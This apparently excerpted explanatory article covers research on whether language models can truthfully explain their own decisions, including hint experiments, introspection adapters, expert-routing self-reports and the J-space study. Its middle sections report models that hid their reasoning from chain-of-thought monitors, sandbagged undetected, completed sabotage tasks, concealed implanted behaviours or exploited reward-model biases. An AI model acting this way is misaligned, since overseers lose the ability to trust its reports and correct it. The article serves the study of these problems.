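| How do I keep my dog away from chocolate? | 0.05 | 0.05 |

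Both systems might explain the first refusal by saying, "I refused because the request was harmful." That explanation implies that the system would also refuse the second request and answer the third, but only one of the systems would do both.

The engineer has to change the harm and the word together as well as separately. A system that refuses when it finds either one would refuse the first three requests with probability 0.8. Removing only the word or only the harm would not change that probability, so an engineer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

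This test takes fewer runs with a readout, because the readout gives the exact probability of refusal for each version of the request. Without one, the engineer has to count refusals, and 100 runs of each version would be enough to detect a fall to 0.05 but not one to 0.77.

Chance also limits how well a system can explain a single decision. Suppose removing the word lowers the probability of refusal from 0.8 to 0.6, and the decoder refuses whenever its random number is below that probability. If the number is below 0.6, the decoder refuses with or without the word, but if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, the decoder refuses only because of the word. The word therefore makes the difference in a quarter of the refusals. The network has no access to the random number, so the most it could accurately report about one refusal is a 25% chance that the word was decisive.

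### When stated reasons miss the cause

Psychologists have long doubted that people can explain their own decisions. A well-known example is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper, "Telling more than we can know". In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) cite it among studies that found people less accurate about what influenced their choices, but note that other studies found them fairly accurate. In the best result the 2025 paper cites, the importance people said they gave to different features of an option correlated at about 0.80 with the importance inferred from their choices.

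Language models can also give incomplete or false accounts of how they reached an answer. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that determined its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model, when asked how it had added two numbers, described the schoolbook method although it had used a different one. The model could have learned that explanation from its training text without any access to its own arithmetic.

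Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions. If a model gave one answer without the hint and another with it, the hint had changed the answer. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the hint.

A model may fail to identify a cause of its answer even when asked about it directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether removing the hint would change its answer. The correct reply was yes in about half the cases, but without special training the model said yes only 0.4% of the time.

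Reasoning that a model writes before answering has an advantage over an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model uses its earlier steps as input when it generates the rest. A written step can therefore be a real cause of the answer, even if the text leaves out other causes. Developers use this by monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that monitoring a model through its chain of thought had become harder with its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled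 for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it hides its reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. But if a model can leave out an incriminating reason when it tries, then finding no such reason in its text is weaker evidence that it didn't have one.

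Changes in architecture could also reduce what the text reveals. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

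### Training models to state their weights

If models don't give accurate reasons by default, developers could train them to. This requires examples in which the trainers know the right answer.

To create such examples, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, without showing the models the random weights behind those choices. They then asked the models to state the weights. Atkinson and colleagues later used a similar design.

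The table shows the correlation between the weights each trained model stated and the weights inferred from its new choices. The inferred weights are the ground truth because a model may not learn the intended weights exactly, and an accurate report should describe the weights it uses.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
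| Trained on choices and on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For GPT-4o, the stated weights accounted for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the inferred weights after training on choices, and about 55% after training on reports as well. The second round of training used correct reports for half of the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half.

This training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The researchers asked for decisions on behalf of 100 new characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because a model can use common sense to guess what Jean Valjean would like, which it couldn't do with random weights. The study didn't compare the reports with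 another model's guesses to rule this out. It also didn't test whether the training helps with anything other than choices between options with several features.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. As with the model trained on insecure code, the training may have changed the models' choices and self-descriptions together.

### Explaining internal computations

Li and colleagues used the results of experiments on the model as their ground truth. They kept the original model fixed and trained a copy of it to predict the results, so this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. They also trained a different model to make the same predictions.

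In one experiment, researchers replaced part of the network's activity. For example, while the model processed "Paris is the capital of", they inserted activations from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. In another, they removed the hint from a multiple-choice question. In both experiments, the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. The table shows how often it got both parts right.

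| Experiment and model explained | Trained copy | Other model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Replaced activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removed hint, Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| Removed hint, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% | 21.0% |

Training roughly doubled Qwen's accuracy about the effect of a hint, the kind of cause that reasoning models had often left out. Training didn't help Llama, whose guesses about the new answer stayed close to chance. Qwen also predicted Llama's answers better than a copy of Llama did. Li and colleagues attribute this to Llama being worse at explaining in general, since it still explained itself better than it explained Qwen.

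The explainers predicted the effects of replacing activations almost as well when they no longer received the inserted activations. Accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9% for Qwen and from 48.6% to 45.2% for Llama. The explainers could apparently predict many results from the text and from patterns learned in training.

The third task was to describe what a direction in the model's activations responds to, such as the names of cities. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the model's real activations. On whole activations, which the explainers hadn't trained on, a copy of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 49.7 out of 100. Its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 49.3, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. As in the cross-prediction experiments, the advantage seems to come from similarity to the target, so other models can have it too.

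This similarity still helps when training data is limited. With 0.8% of the training data, the Llama copy reached 71% of its final performance on held-out features, while Qwen reached only 35%. An unrelated model has to learn how the target represents things before it can describe them.

### Introspection adapters

Developers often want to know what a model has learned to do in general, because training can give it harmful habits by accident or through sabotage. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One version, for example, played a car mechanic who downplays safety problems. The researchers then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each version describe its own behaviour when asked. They used the implanted behaviours as the ground truth for these descriptions.

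The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that the adapter had never encountered. The models had learned not to confess these behaviours. An AI investigator could question each model and make ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, one of the guesses was right for 59% of models on average, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

The adapter also worked on models trained to answer harmful requests written in code. A summary of its reports identified the problem in 57.8% of attempts, with five guesses allowed. The reports described the models' willingness to answer harmful requests, but not the code.

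In another test, a language model described some of its habits without giving the reason behind them. Researchers had trained it to exploit 52 known biases in reward models, which are programs that score replies during training. It admitted to 2 of these behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but never stated that it was trying to get high scores, the aim that connected them.

The adapter's main weakness is that it often reports behaviours a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging). These models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. At these rates, if 10 of 100 models sandbagged and all 100 gave one reply each, about 3 sandbaggers and 14 other models would report sandbagging, so fewer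 than one report in five would be correct.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly draws out information that the model already has, much as Macar and colleagues concluded about their bias vector. Adding a similar vector to a single layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues leave open whether this counts as introspection.

### Reports on ordinary internal states

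Geiping's experiments from October 2026 are a stricter test, because the text doesn't reveal the right answer. In many recent models, each layer contains a group of smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them to process each token. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time.

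Training a model to report its internal states also changes those states, so answers recorded in advance soon become wrong. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run of the network that he was using for training. He also gave less weight to questions that a model could answer by memorising which expert a word usually goes to.

The models learned to answer most types of question. One exception was questions about what share of the routing weight went to the top expert. What they learned about experts carried over to longer conversations, and even to questions about how the network had processed an earlier answer about experts.

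When two experts are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences can change which one wins, even if the text is identical. In these cases, the trained models usually named one of the two experts but could only guess which had won, so they didn't meet Geiping's condition that a report should change when the internal state does. They did better when he deliberately changed the routing, scoring well above chance in most versions of that test.

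Even a perfect report of this kind wouldn't give the reason for a decision. A user who knows which expert processed the word "poison" still doesn't know whether the system would have refused the same request if it had been worded differently.

### Accurate reports without access

Training rewards a correct report no matter how the model arrives at it. Suppose a developer trains a model to explain 1,000 of its refusals, 900 caused by potential harm and 100 by a keyword. If the model always gives harm as the reason, it will be right 90% of the time but wrong about all the keyword refusals, which the developer most needs to find. With equal numbers of each kind, the same strategy would score only 50%, and the developer could see the problem.

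Belinda Li, first author on the study of hints and replaced activations, gives an example of this difficulty. In the phrase "Paris is the capital of", anyone can tell that "Paris" and "capital" matter more to the next word than "the" does, so a model can learn to say this without examining its own computation. She therefore argues that researchers have to select training examples carefully, possibly during training.

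She also wants the connection to work in both directions. If a medical model learns to say that it ignores users' suggestions when making a diagnosis, those suggestions should influence its diagnoses less. Without that connection, training on reports could teach a model to describe good reasoning without changing its decisions.

### Which contents can reach words

A system can report only information that it can turn into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction in a layer's activations that most raises the model's chance of producing that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They described activations as combinations of a few of these directions, which they call the J-space.

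The J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in activations, but it has a large influence on what the model reports. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers replaced the model's representation of its choice with that of another item in the same category. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced only the J-space part of the representation, and in 5% when they replaced only the rest, which makes up more than 90% of it.

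Some decisions don't depend on the J-space. When Claude continues a text with short lines, it has to track their length to know where to break the next one. The J-space contained almost no numbers during this task, and changing line lengths in the forties to lengths in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space and Claude answered "46". The same change then made it answer "65".

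If someone asked the model why it broke a line where it did, it might correctly cite the line's length. But that answer could come from a representation that formed in response to the question and played no part in the decision.

The same separation appeared with a Spanish passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to people, who can describe a deliberate plan but not the processes that adjust their posture.

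Decisions that require several steps of reasoning are more promising cases for accurate self-report. In one experiment, the model learned that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and then had to decide whether to repeat that choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space before it answered, and swapping them reversed its choice. The model could put this representation into words, and the representation was also a cause of the decision, so an accurate report of the reason was at least possible.

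However, the method only approximates what a model can express. It works with single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several words. Also, a model that can put a representation into words in some contexts may not do so when asked for a reason.

### Why no report can be complete

Even if a model could describe any part of its computation, it couldn't describe all of it. A standard 70-billion-parameter model performs at least 70 billion multiplications to produce one token. A report that used one token for each multiplication would be at least 70 billion tokens long, and producing each of those tokens would require at least another 70 billion multiplications.

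The same limit applies to any system that tries to record every step of its computation, including the steps it takes to write the record. If recording one step takes two steps, after 1,000 steps the record covers at most 500. A program can print its own code because the code has a fixed length, but a record of a run keeps growing as the program writes it. Engineers can store a complete record of an earlier run on another machine, but it would be far too long for anyone to read.

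A useful explanation therefore has to leave out almost all the details of the computation. Belinda Li doubts that most users would benefit from knowing which neuron a model used, but a more general explanation may be less faithful to the computation. In the example with the two systems, "harm" and "the word poison" are very short descriptions of a large network, yet each would let a user predict how one of the systems responds to all four requests.

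### The case for trained reports

Trained reports can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produces them. Belinda Li imagines a doctor asking a model why it diagnosed acid reflux and getting an answer in ordinary language, without needing a specialist to examine the network. An adapter takes a lot of compute to train but little to apply to many versions of a model. In an earlier study, ten other methods had failed to reliably identify the sandbagging models, so even the adapter's weak signal was an improvement.

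Plunkett and colleagues suggest another benefit, which they haven't yet tested. Many researchers consider it unsafe to train a model's chain of thought directly, because the model might learn to hide its reasoning. Training the model to describe its decisions accurately in other settings might make its chain of thought more faithful without creating an incentive to hide reasoning.

Their most practical suggestion is to treat self-reports as hypotheses. Suppose an engineer can keep or remove each of 20 features of a request that might have caused a refusal. Testing every combination would take more than a million versions of the request. If the system reports that the word "poison" caused the refusal and that harm didn't matter, the engineer can check both claims with four versions. If removing the word lowers the probability of refusal only from 0.80 to 0.78, the system has identified a real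 influence but not the main one.
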